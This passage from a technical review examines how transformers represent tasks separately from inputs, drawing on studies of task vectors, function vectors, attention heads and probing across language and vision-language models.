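| French | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Every average is the same as before, so the task vectors and token encodings are too. The sum for "hot" under the antonym task is still 7, but the actual state is 10. The difference of 3 is the interaction, which is 3 or −3 for the other three states.

To measure the interaction, Yan and colleagues square each part and add up the squares over all combinations of task and token:

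interaction share = interaction / (task + input + interaction)

The share is 0 / (4 + 16 + 0) = 0 in the first table and 36 / (4 + 16 + 36) = 0.64 in the second. A real hidden state contains many numbers, so the researchers add up the squares over all of them.

In both tables, switching from French to antonyms adds 2 on average, so the task vector is 2. That is the correct change for both words in the first table. In the second, the state for "hot" should rise by 8 and the state for "small" should fall by 4. Adding 2 to the French state for "hot" gives 4, which is the French state for "small". A researcher who only averages over many queries can't tell the two tables apart.

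The interaction share also has a weakness, because it depends on how much the inputs differ. If the two words had encodings of 20 and −20, the share in the second table would fall to 0.02, although the interaction would still be nine times as large as the task part. A small share is therefore weak evidence that the task and input add as independent parts, unless the task part is also reasonably large.

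### Dice, Markov chains and regression

Yan and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on sequences that follow a hidden rule. The model receives only the sequence and predicts what comes next, so the rule serves as the task and the current token as the input. For the measurements below, each model had three possible rules.

In the dice experiment, each rule is a loaded six-sided die and the tokens are its rolls. In the Markov experiment, each rule is a table with the probability of moving from any of six states to any other. In the regression experiment, each rule is a set of six weights. The sequence contains six numbers, then their weighted sum plus some noise, then six new numbers, and so on.

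The experiments differ in whether the model has to combine the rule with the current token. Rolls of a given die are independent, so the best prediction depends only on the rule, meaning which die is being rolled. In a Markov chain, it depends on both the rule and the current state, and in regression it depends on both the weights and the six new numbers.

Yan and colleagues first checked that the rule and the current token account for most of the hidden state. At the end of a long sequence, the two together explained at least 91 percent of its variance in every layer reported. The table gives the interaction's share of this explained variance. It covers all six layers in each of the dice and Markov models, and every second layer from 4 to 14 in the 16-layer regression model, counting the first layer as 0.

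| Model | 1st layer shown | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Markov | <0.001 | 0.004 | 0.019 | 0.125 | 0.420 | 0.512 |
| Regression | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.081 | 0.117 |

Yan and colleagues take these results as support for the additive model in most layers. The dice result is the least surprising, since the dice model never needs to combine the two parts. In the Markov model, the interaction makes up more than a tenth of the explained variance in three of the six layers, and about half in the last layer.

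The near-zero values in the Markov model's first two layers are also weak evidence, because those layers hold little information about the rule. After Yan and colleagues accounted for the current token and the model's output scores, the rule explained only 3 to 5 percent of the remaining variance in those layers, compared with about 70 percent in the third and fourth. The third layer is therefore the best evidence for a clean split between task and input, because its task part is strong and its interaction share is only 0.019.

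### Why the interaction grows

To explain the late interaction, Yan and colleagues added the model's output scores to their description of the hidden state and found that these scores accounted for nearly all of the interaction. They conclude that the late layers are computing the next prediction and that the apparent breakdown of additivity is "not a genuine task-token interaction".

That conclusion depends on a narrow meaning of "genuine". In a Markov chain, the output scores depend on the combination of rule and current state. The interaction lines up with these scores, which identifies it as the emerging answer, but it is still a part of the model's internal state that no sum of a task part and an input part can reproduce.

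In fact, many tasks require an interaction before the output. Suppose that a model has to say whether a sparrow or a trout can fly, or whether it can swim. Let *s* be its score for "yes" minus its score for "no". If the final hidden state were an exact sum, *s* would be one too, because the last step from the state to the scores is linear apart from a rescaling. Then

*s*(fly, sparrow) + *s*(swim, trout) = *s*(fly, trout) + *s*(swim, sparrow)

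For the usual answers, both terms on the left must be positive and both terms on the right negative, so the equation cannot hold. A model that answers all four questions correctly must therefore have combined the task with the animal somewhere before the output. This means a large interaction in the last layers is not evidence that the model failed to represent the two separately in earlier layers.

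### Does the model use the task part separately?

The additive model could describe the hidden states well even if later layers didn't use the task part on its own. Yan and colleagues tested whether later layers do this by changing only the task part.

Early in a sequence, it is still unclear which rule applies. The state then contains a weighted mixture of the three task vectors, and the weights closely follow the probability of each rule given the sequence so far. The researchers replaced this mixture with a random one, such as half of one task vector and a quarter of each of the others, and left the rest of the state alone. If later layers use the weights, the new prediction should combine the three rules' predictions in the same proportions.

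The prediction moved most of the way to the target. The gap between them, measured as KL divergence (which is zero when two distributions are identical), fell from 0.11 to 0.03 in the dice model and from 0.23 to 0.06 in the Markov model. In the regression model, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1. Assigning the vectors to the wrong rules left a divergence of 0.14 to 0.20, so moving the model's internal state within the right plane was not enough. The Markov result is the most informative because the correct prediction also depends on the chain's current state, and the researchers had not changed how the model encodes that.

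This arrangement applies to rules that the model has memorised. In further experiments, three common rules produced 90 percent of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 rare rules produced the rest. With enough rare rules, the models also learned to predict sequences from rules that never appeared in training. The models' states on these sequences were almost at right angles to the common rules' task vectors.

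When Yan and colleagues removed the task-vector directions from the middle layers of a Markov model, the model lost all of its usual benefit from context on common rules, but only 13 percent of it on new rules. Removing another small set of directions eliminated 2 percent of the benefit on common rules and nearly 100 percent on new ones. The model seems to use different parts of its hidden state to recognise a familiar rule and to work out a new one.

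### When there is no compact summary

The additive model also assumes that the state depends on little besides the task and the current token. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Yan and colleagues hid strings of 20 balanced brackets (a shorter example is "(()())") among random digits. Each of the 16,796 possible strings counted as a separate task. To predict a closing bracket, the model may need information about an opening one far back in the sequence.

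At positions that required such long-range matching, the task and the last three brackets explained almost none of the variance. The number of brackets still open explained 16 to 42 percent, and the full series of brackets so far explained about 97 percent. The model therefore kept a detailed record of the sequence instead of reducing it to a summary such as the number of open brackets, and the usual definition of a task vector no longer applied.

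A hidden string of brackets is an unusual task, so it is unclear how often the same problem arises in ordinary language. The problem occurs when no fixed number of recent tokens is enough to predict the next one. A long memory alone doesn't cause it, because the additive pattern held in Markov chains whose next state depends on the previous ten states. Li and colleagues' counting tasks, which transferred poorly, may be a milder case.

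The evidence is less direct for pretrained models. Yan and colleagues tested 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 12 of Todd and colleagues' word tasks. As the number of demonstrations grew, the states moved towards the average state for the correct task, and the task vectors described them best in the middle layers. Gemma 3 4B was an exception. When the researchers applied an unnatural transformation to the words in the tasks, the states were nearly orthogonal to the original task vectors.

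Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern when Llama 3.1 8B Instruct read statements by one of three fictional people. The weight on the right person's vector rose from one third with no statements to 0.95 with 128. But a state can approach its task's average and still contain a large interaction, as the second invented table shows. They also did not change the states of these pretrained models, so they describe this evidence as observational.

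### How a model can keep the parts apart and then combine them

Markov chains also allow researchers to trace the mechanism. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed collection of chains, each with ten states. When the collection was small, the models memorised the chains. The circuit they learned has three steps. The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second layer's attention averages these encodings over the sequence, and the final feed-forward network combines the average with the current state:

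*φ* = average encoding of the neighbouring pairs

prediction = *ψ*(current state, *φ*)

Here *φ* identifies the chain. In a long sequence, *φ* depends very little on the current state, because each pair contributes only a small share of the average. Gibson and colleagues ran a model on a sequence from one chain and patched in *φ* from another. The model then predicted the next state using the second chain's table of probabilities.

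This circuit would produce the pattern in Yan and colleagues' Markov model. The task and the current state reach the last network, *ψ*, through separate routes and interact when *ψ* combines them. The circuit also explains how a task representation can be portable and still interact with the input at a late stage.

With more than about 94 chains, however, the models learned to use an induction head to find earlier occurrences of the current state and read off what had followed them. This method doesn't need an internal state that identifies the chain, and the current state determines which parts of the sequence matter. With fewer than roughly 7,000 chains, the models eventually switched from this method to memorising as training continued. So whether a model forms a separate task state can depend on how varied its training data are and how long it trains, even when the task appears the same.

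### Swapping the operation and the operand

Researchers can't trace every step in a large language model this way. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built an approximate copy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which 30 million features replace the neurons of the feed-forward networks. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers used the copy to form hypotheses about which features influence which others, then tested these hypotheses on the original model.

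One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Claude correctly answered "Austin". Suppressing the features for Dallas weakened the features for Texas but had little effect on a group of features that promote naming a capital. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened that group and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The operation (naming the capital) and the operand (the state) could therefore change separately.

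The multilingual experiments in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* come closer to the "hot" example. They separately swapped the operation from antonym to synonym, the operand from "small" to "hot", and the language of the prompt. All three swaps worked. The strength needed for each swap was similar across languages, which suggests that the same features serve several languages.

The synonym swap needed about four times the features' normal activation. If the state were a sum and the features captured the whole operation, normal strength should have been enough. The features may have captured only part of the operation, or the later layers may have depended on a combination the swap didn't reproduce. Lindsey and colleagues also say that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are successes. The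 swaps therefore show that a separation can exist in a large model, but not how common it is.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replicated the experiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the operation harder to isolate. It used 54 prompts asking for the opposites of six words in nine languages. Some neurons responded to the language, some to the word's meaning, and some to the scale on which the word and its opposite lie. No single neuron represented "antonym" in every case. The operation was therefore less localised than the word, though a common antonym direction could still exist, since a function vector can be spread over many neurons.

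### Mappings that run both ways

A fixed task part has to work for every query. This is difficult if the required operation depends on the query, as in a prompt that maps "a" to "A" but "B" to "b". Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, predicted that a single injected vector would fail on such two-way mappings.

Their argument starts from simplified transformers with linear attention, which learn to predict *y* from *x* when the two are related by a matrix. In such a model, the arrow before the answer comes to hold a weighted sum of the demonstrations. Dong and colleagues propose that this sum, once injected into a new prompt, works as if it were one demonstration. If its input and output are *p* and *q*, the model's estimate of the matrix is proportional to

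*W* = *q p*ᵀ

so the prediction for a query *x* is *W x* = *q* (*p* · *x*). The bracket is just a number, so every prediction is a multiple of *q*. A matrix of this kind has rank one.

A two-way mapping requires *W x* = *y* and *W y* = *x*. Both *x* and *y* must then be multiples of *q*, so *y* = *c x* for some number *c*. Applying *W* twice takes *x* to *c*²*x*, which must equal *x*, so *c* is 1 or −1. The only pairs that work are identical (*y* = *x*) or exact opposites (*y* = −*x*).

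Dong and colleagues then tested LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations. The table compares the model's accuracy on each mapping in one direction with its accuracy when the prompt mixes both.

| Mapping | Vector, left to right | Vector, right to left | Demonstrations, both directions | Vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present and "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
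| Singular and plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English and Italian | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English and French | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Present and past | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The letter-case result is the most convincing. The model solved the task perfectly with demonstrations, but with the vector its accuracy was close to 50 percent, which Dong and colleagues treat as chance. It usually gave the right letter but failed to choose the right case. The last two rows are weaker evidence about vectors, because the model often failed those tasks with demonstrations too. The vector worked for copying letters (0.98) and for antonyms (0.73, against 0.83 with demonstrations), and Dong and colleagues match these tasks to the two exceptions in the proof.

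The proof doesn't explain these results well, though, because it rules out too much. A rank-one matrix can only produce multiples of one vector. Copying 26 letters requires 26 different outputs, so even this exception works only if all the letters lie on one line. Ordinary one-way tasks such as translation face the same limit, yet the vector does well on them. Later layers of a real model must therefore do something more complicated with the vector, as Todd and colleagues' experiments suggest.

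The injected vector also doesn't behave much like a single demonstration in practice. In LLaMA 13B, it gave 85 percent accuracy on a group of grammatical tasks, compared with 56 percent for one real demonstration. On translation, the vector gave 74 percent and the demonstration 58 percent.

Yan and colleagues' mixtures suggest another explanation. Mixed demonstrations may put the model in a state halfway between "to upper case" and "to lower case", which would favour the right letter without determining its case. With real demonstrations in the prompt, the model could use the query to select which of them to follow. Researchers could test this by checking whether the two-way vector lies between the two one-way vectors, and whether its effect depends on whether they record it after an upper-case or a lower-case letter.

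Dong and colleagues also tried injecting a different vector at every arrow in a prompt with a few demonstrations. On two-way tasks, this raised accuracy by only one to two percentage points over injecting a single vector into the same prompts, so using several fixed vectors evidently doesn't solve the problem either.

### Rules spread over several answers

Some rules only become clear from several demonstrations together. In *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA 7B strings of letters labelled 1 if they had more than five letters and 0 otherwise. One labelled string gives little information about the cutoff, whereas one example of a country and its capital is often enough to identify the task. The model needed more than seven demonstrations to exceed 80 percent accuracy on the string task.

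Zheng and colleagues patched the last token's state into a prompt without useful demonstrations. This worked for capitals but left accuracy on the string task near chance. They then patched the states at all the answers into a prompt whose own answers were random. The table gives the accuracy of both methods on several rules. For the first method, it uses a vector averaged over many prompts.

| When the answer is 1 | Demonstrations | One averaged vector | States at all the answers |
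|---|---|---|---|
| More than five letters, using only "a" and "b" | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| More than five letters, using any letters | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| The digit is at least 5 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| The second number is at least as large as the first (8 demonstrations) | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| The same rule (16 demonstrations) | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Zheng and colleagues say that the distributed states always did better than the single averaged vector, but the averaged vector did slightly better on the digit rule. Most of the other differences are modest, and neither method works as well as real demonstrations. The results still suggest that the last token's state doesn't hold the whole rule.

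They also suggest that, by the middle layers, the state at each answer holds what its example implies about the rule, not just a copy of the example. Removing information about the string's length from these states sharply reduced accuracy in early layers but made little difference in the middle layers, where patching worked best. By then, what the states hold about the rule no longer seems to depend on the length itself.

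This fits the distinction between recognising a familiar task and learning a new one. LLaMA presumably learned about capitals during training and only has to recognise that the task is to name them. It probably did not learn a boundary between five and six letters, so it may compare each new string with the examples. In that case, the information it uses from the demonstrations would depend on the query.

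Factors other than familiarity also matter. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested GPT-J and Qwen3 4B on two tasks, using sentences such as "I do not call customer service often." One task was to find the negation word, here "not". The other was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it negates. They kept only the sentences that a model had handled correctly with ten demonstrations.

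Function vectors reached about 90 percent accuracy on the negation word in GPT-J and 80 percent in Qwen3, but on scope, function and task vectors reached between 0 and 50 percent, depending on the model and the format. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that multi-word answers may be harder to induce. That can't be the whole explanation, because the vectors also did badly when the model only had to give the last word of the scope. Finding the scope depends on the structure of each sentence, so a fixed vector may not specify enough of the procedure. But even with demonstrations, the models reached only 25 and 33 percent on the last-word version, so perhaps they never formed a good task state for it.

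### A different vector for each query

If one vector doesn't suit every query, the obvious remedy is to compute a new one each time. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models*, trained a small language model to read the query and produce a vector for every layer of a larger model:

new state at layer *l* = old state + *λ v*(*l*, *x*)

where *x* is the query and *λ* sets the strength. The larger model's weights stay fixed, while the small model learns from examples with correct answers. Kang and colleagues report better accuracy than methods with fixed vectors on a collection of 20 tasks, using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

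The vector changes with the query, so the intervention adds an interaction between task and input by design. Its success shows that a fixed vector can be improved on, but not that the larger model normally represents its tasks this way. The small model could work out part of the answer and put that into the vector. Kang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method can make the same changes to hidden states as LoRA, a common way of training small additions to a model's weights. The method is therefore closer to further training than to reading out an existing task state.

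*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* looks for input-dependent operations in a model's hidden states. It uses Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and three sets of 16 items: the numbers 0 to 15, the letters "a" to "p", and four-digit binary strings. The model is asked for an item's successor ("next"), its predecessor ("previous"), or its mirror image. For each number, the experiment subtracts the hidden state under "next" from the state under "previous", then adds this difference to the state for a letter under "next".

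For example, adding the difference for the number 3 to the state for "i" should change the answer from "j" to "h". On average, the differences produced 55 percent of the shift that a real change of instruction causes. Random vectors of the same length produced about 3 percent, and differences between the wrong pair of operations produced 29 percent, so about half of the effect was specific to the operation.

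Only one of 36 combinations of wording, item sets and operations passed in both rounds of the experiment. In the second round, the model performed well enough to measure only six, so the other 35 did not all fail a fair test. The larger problem is that the experiment doesn't compare its method with adding a fixed vector. If the additive model were exactly right, every number would give the same difference, and the method would work just as well. The difference given by 3 even helped at "i", the ninth letter, which doesn't correspond to 3. The result is compatible with an input-dependent operation, but also with one direction that all the items share. Adding the average difference to every letter would show whether the individual differences contain anything useful beyond it.

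### Which tasks and layers allow a clean split?

A clean split between task and input is most likely to appear after the layer where the model identifies the task and before the layer where it starts to form the answer. In Yan and colleagues' Markov model, this is a narrow band around the third of six layers. Large language models probably have a similar band at middle depth, which would fit Todd and colleagues' finding that function vectors lose their effect about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

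A task is most likely to separate cleanly from its input when it is familiar and the same operation applies to every input, as with naming capitals or changing verbs from present to past. A clean split is less likely when the operation depends on the input, when the model has to work out the rule by comparing several examples, or when it has to keep track of earlier text in detail. The split also depends on what the model has learned, so one model may represent a task in a single state while another spreads it across several.

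For large models, this conclusion rests mainly on which transfers succeeded and which failed. A more direct test would run each of several familiar tasks on the same set of words and measure the interaction between task and word at each layer, comparing it with both the task part and the total variance. Researchers could then delete the interaction at one layer and see whether the answers change. Some of the interaction may reflect missing information about the word. If demonstrations remove what a task doesn't need, as Cho and colleagues argue, then the encoding of "hot" depends on the task even before the model begins to form an answer.

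## What happens to the encoding of the input when the task changes?

To give the opposite of "hot", a model doesn't need the word's French translation or its last letter. The preservation test checks whether a probe can still recover such properties when the task doesn't use them. The result may depend on where researchers place the probe, because the query's tokens hold the model's encoding of the word, while the model prepares its answer at the last token of the prompt.

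Losing a property at the last token would be less serious than losing it at the query's tokens. The model would have left the property out of the current answer, but later tokens could still get it by attending to "hot". If the property were lost at the query's tokens, it could be unavailable for the rest of the text. A property may also be missing from the last token because no attention head ever brought it there, in which case the model hasn't removed anything.

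### A filter at the last token

The prompt "Donald Trump, label:" doesn't specify what kind of label the user wants, so a model may answer "President" when the user wanted "Male". According to Cho and colleagues, the last token's state holds information for both answers until demonstrations remove what the task doesn't need.

They first tested whether they could produce a similar effect themselves. They gave Llama 3.2 1B sentences from film reviews in the form "sentence: … sentiment:", without demonstrations, and the model gave the right label only 4.5 percent of the time. They then passed the last token's state through a filter at one layer:

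*h*′ = *h* *W*₁ *W*₂

Here *W*₁ reduces the state's 2,048 numbers to a handful, and *W*₂ expands these back to 2,048. Cho and colleagues trained both matrices to make the model give the right label, while keeping the model's weights fixed. They also stopped the last token from attending to earlier tokens after the filter. Even a filter that reduced the state to two numbers made the model much more accurate. The sentence's sentiment was therefore already present at the last token, although the model rarely output it.

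The researchers then changed the labels from "positive" and "negative" to "A" and "B". Retraining only *W*₂ gave an accuracy of 0.84, close to the 0.88 from retraining both matrices, while retraining only *W*₁ gave 0.00. It seems that *W*₁ picks out the sentiment, whatever the labels are, and *W*₂ turns it into particular answer words.

But this result shows that the filter adds information as well as removing it. Nothing in a film review links a positive opinion to the letter "A", so *W*₂ must add that link, and we can't conclude that removal alone would have been enough. The experiment also gives only limited evidence about a state with no task, because the word "sentiment" in the prompt already named the property that the filter recovered.

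### Removal or amplification?

Next, Cho and colleagues looked for a similar process in the unmodified model. They collected the last token's states from 1,024 prompts for each number of demonstrations and calculated two measures:

eccentricity = variance along the main direction / total variance

covariance flux = total variance after the filter / total variance before the filter

Eccentricity measures how much of the states' variation lies along a single direction, and covariance flux estimates how much of it concerns the task. In the middle and late layers, both measures generally rose with the number of demonstrations. Eccentricity reached about 60 percent, and in the later layers the flux rose and levelled off together with accuracy.

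These measures are shares of a total, so they can't distinguish removing some information from amplifying the rest. The table gives invented variances for three properties of a text, with a filter that lets only sentiment through.

| | Sentiment | Topic | Length | Eccentricity | Covariance flux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Demonstrations shrink topic and length | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
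| Demonstrations amplify sentiment | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two rows have the same scores, but in the last row the topic varies as much as it did without demonstrations, so a probe should still be able to read it. (Eccentricity falls in both rows because topic was the main direction at first. Cho and colleagues saw a similar dip on the film reviews before eccentricity rose.) Amplifying sentiment could still make the topic less influential, since transformers rescale a state before each layer uses it. The measures are good evidence that the task takes up a larger share of the last token's state, but they don't show that any particular unneeded property has become unreadable.

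### The heads behind the effect

To find the components responsible, Cho and colleagues switched off one attention head at a time and measured the flux again. They call a head a denoising head if switching it off clearly lowers the flux. Few of these heads are induction heads, and most of them matter for only some of the datasets.

The researchers then switched off all the denoising heads they had found and compared this with switching off the same number of random heads. They tested the model with the query's correct label among the demonstrations, where the model can copy it, and without it. In a task with two labels, leaving out the correct label means that every demonstration has the wrong label for the query. Each cell gives the average accuracy in percent with all heads, without the denoising heads, and without the random heads.

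| Model | Correct label present | Correct label absent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73.4 / 56.5 / 69.0 | 14.5 / 1.1 / 10.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.5 / 75.1 / 79.7 | 21.7 / 7.5 / 18.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 76.4 / 70.3 / 76.4 | 23.5 / 11.6 / 26.8 |

When the correct label is absent, the denoising heads account for most of the remaining accuracy in the two Llama models and about half of it in Qwen. The larger models might have lost more accuracy if the researchers had searched all their layers. The heads clearly affect accuracy, but it is less clear that they do so by removing information. In one denoising head that helped on several datasets, the last token attended almost entirely to the query's tokens. Switching off such a head could lower the flux because the head normally brings relevant information from the query to the last token.

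The removal account may not apply to written instructions, which hardly changed either measure in Llama 3.2 1B. Cho and colleagues conclude that instructions work through a different mechanism, which would fit the small overlap between the heads that matter for instructions and those that matter for demonstrations. However, the model's average accuracy was only 24 percent even with an instruction that named the possible labels, compared with 71 percent with eight demonstrations. A model that follows instructions better might give a different result.

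The filter also failed on countries and their capitals, although it helped with naming people's professions. Many people share a profession, so a model can discard what distinguishes them and still answer correctly. A capital belongs to only one country, so the answer still identifies the country. Antonyms and single-word translations are also close to one-to-one, so the removal account may not apply to the "hot" example.

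### Does unneeded information reach the last token?

A more direct test is to ask about one property of a word and probe for another. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues did this with spelling in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), using 16 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One of their prompts was 'The last letter of the word "cat" is'. They trained probes on words such as "cat" and tested them on unseen words. They counted only accuracy above what could be achieved from simple facts about the word, such as its length.

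Asking for a word's last letter made that letter much easier to decode at the last token than mentioning the word in a sentence that asked nothing. About 70 percent of this gain disappeared when the prompt instead asked a question about the same word with a numerical answer. The corresponding loss for the word's most frequent letter was 40 percent. The first letter was easy to decode even without a question. Changing the task can therefore make an unneeded property harder to decode at the last token, but how much harder depends on the property.

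Acharya and colleagues found that most of the signal specific to the question appears in the second half of the layers and is stronger in larger models. In Qwen3 0.6B, the word's last letter was harder to decode at the last token than at the word itself (0.257 above the baseline, compared with 0.307). In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it was easier to decode at the last token (0.434 compared with 0.344). The last token in the larger model evidently holds more than a weaker copy of the word's encoding. The model may have combined information from several tokens, done further computation, or put the letter into a form that is easier to decode with a linear probe.

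Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, studied which parts of the input affect the last token. Their prompts listed three facts about a small network, such as whether there is a link from A to B, and then asked about the first or the second fact. Because the question came last, it could not change the states at the facts. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, they added a task vector from the instruction onwards. This changed the task from reading the first fact to reading the second, though the written question stayed the same. Subtracting the vector made the reverse change. On all 512 prompts where the two facts called for different answers, both models switched from the answer for the fact named in the question to the answer for the other.

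The researchers also measured how much each head's output at the last token changed when they reversed one of the facts. They scored how far each head shifted from the fact named in the question to the other one, where 1 meant a complete switch. In the late layers, the median score was 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen, so most late heads responded almost entirely to whichever fact the task required. This is partly expected, because late heads may carry the answer, which depends on only one fact. But the other fact was still present, unchanged, at its own tokens.

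Selective reading could explain much of what Cho and colleagues describe as removal. If the heads bring mainly relevant information to the last token, there is little irrelevant information to remove. However, *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), which examines how unrelated text disrupts answers, finds that irrelevant content can coexist at the last token with information that supports the correct answer.

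### Separating the evidence from the answer

A model can also have the right answer available and not give it. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, separated having the answer available from giving it by training two vectors, which they add to the token embeddings before the first layer. The readout vector is added to the last token and the words that introduce the answer. The context vector is added to most of the rest of the prompt, including the image and the question. The model's weights stay fixed, and each task uses the same pair of vectors for every query.

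On questions about images, Idefics2 scored 47.6 percent without demonstrations, 67.4 percent with eight, and 73.4 percent with the two vectors. On Hendel and colleagues' 18 word tasks, the vectors averaged 91.5 percent accuracy across five language models, slightly above the 90.8 percent achieved with 15 demonstrations.

Ding and colleagues then added the Idefics2 vectors separately and together. With neither vector, the first token of the correct answer often ranked highest among the task's possible answers, but the model almost never produced it. Adding the context vector made the correct answer rank first more often but rarely changed the model's output. The readout vector alone was enough to make the model answer, and adding both vectors worked best.

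The vectors also affected the last token differently. Most of the readout vector's effect was the same for every prompt, as we would expect if it sets the form of the answer. From the middle layers on, the context vector's effect depended on the prompt, even though the vector itself was the same for every prompt. In the additive model's terms, the context vector produces an interaction. Ding and colleagues conclude that it supplies evidence specific to the query, which could come from the image, the question or both.

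Cho and colleagues' filter divides similarly into two halves, where one selects the content and the other determines the words. In both studies, even before the intervention, much of the content needed for the answer was available at the last token, so a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model has lost the relevant information. Neither study shows that models normally make this division, because the researchers trained the filter and the vectors on correct answers.

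### Do the query's own tokens change?

Few experiments hold a text fixed, vary the instruction before it and probe the text's own tokens. The instruction has to come first because a token's state can't depend on later tokens. Prompt order can also affect the model's answer. In multiple-choice prompts that put the passage after the options, the states at the options contain nothing about the passage. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that replacing those states with ones from a prompt with the passage first raised accuracy by 6 points.

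The spelling experiments by Acharya and colleagues come closest to the test we need. In their question prompts, the words "The last letter of" come before "cat", so the question could already have changed the model's state at "cat". In all 16 models, the last letter was slightly easier to decode there than in a neutral sentence. But in a follow-up experiment planned in advance, a trivial change had a similar effect: starting a neutral sentence with "In the word" instead of "The word" raised accuracy by 0.02 to 0.05. The question had no measurable effect beyond that of the trivial change.

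This is good evidence that asking about a letter doesn't make the model encode the word's spelling much more strongly, but weaker evidence that no information is lost. About 70 percent of the spelling signal is already in the word's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, and this embedding is the same whatever the question. The main analysis used the layer where the probe worked best, so it could miss a loss that happens only in later layers. Spelling may also be unusually stable, because a word's letters don't depend on context the way its meaning can. For example, "hot" can refer to temperature or spiciness.

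Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, probed for broader properties, including sentiment, topic and whether a comment is toxic. They put the same texts into 26 templates. Some templates asked about the property being probed, some asked about a different one and some contained random words. Relevant questions didn't consistently make the property easier to decode than irrelevant ones. The same was true when they decoded it from the text's tokens alone.

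The differences were often tiny. On one set of news articles, the researchers also scored how well BERT's states grouped the texts by topic, and the average score was 94.8 for prompts about topic and 94.9 for prompts about sentiment. The topic information seems to have been preserved when the prompt asked about sentiment, but this may be because the models weren't performing the task. The experiments used BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are small models from before instruction tuning.

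*Represented but misread* (2026) compared models before and after post-training by exchanging middle-layer states between the two versions. When the question came after the text, exchanging the states at the text's tokens transferred little of the difference in performance, while exchanging the states after the text transferred much or all of it. When the question came first, no single part of the prompt consistently accounted for the whole difference. The comparison involves a change of training rather than task, but it suggests that a model can come to use a text differently without encoding it very differently.

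### Images and video

Some experiments with images and video also keep the input fixed. In *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs*, Oota, Pahwa and colleagues (2025) gave models the same video with 13 different instructions, such as to write a caption, describe the characters' emotions or say where the video takes place. They mainly wanted to predict brain activity in people watching films, but they also compared the models' states under different instructions.

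The table covers Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, which has 29 layers. It gives the correlation, across pairs of instructions, between how similar their hidden states are and how similar their wording is.

| Model | Layer 5 | Layer 14 | Layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| After instruction tuning | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Oota and colleagues conclude that the tuned model organises its states by task rather than by wording. When they sorted the states into groups, the tuned model's groups matched the type of task slightly better than the wording. The low correlations add little support for the conclusion, because they show only what the states don't follow.

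These results also can't show whether the encoding of the video changed, because the researchers averaged the states over the tokens that the model generated, rather than measuring them at the video's tokens or the last token of the prompt. A caption and a description of emotions contain different words, so their states would differ even if the model had encoded the video identically.

Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) examined the input's own tokens in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*. They put the question before the image in Qwen 2.5 VL 7B and InternVL3 8B, so the image tokens could depend on it. Each image contained a few coloured shapes. When the question asked which shape was to the left of a green square, for example, a probe could predict from a shape's own tokens whether that shape was the answer. The probe's accuracy rose from chance in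 the early layers to a peak in the middle and late ones. It stayed at chance when the text before the image only described shapes.

The researchers turned this difference into a vector and added it to the tokens of another shape. In Qwen, this changed the answer for about 60 percent of counting questions and nearly all questions in the other tasks. The vector usually worked across tasks too, so it seems to mark an object as relevant, whatever the question. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) uses a similar design for models that control robots. It pairs one camera image with several instructions and probes the image for the object the robot should handle.

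Song and colleagues tested whether a prompt changes how the model encodes an object's shape and colour, since it could mark the object as relevant without changing either. They used images without any text to find a direction for each shape and colour, then measured how strongly the image tokens pointed in these directions under different prompts. Compared with a neutral description, "Focus on the shape of each object in the image" strengthened the shape component but had little effect on colour. A prompt about colour did the reverse.

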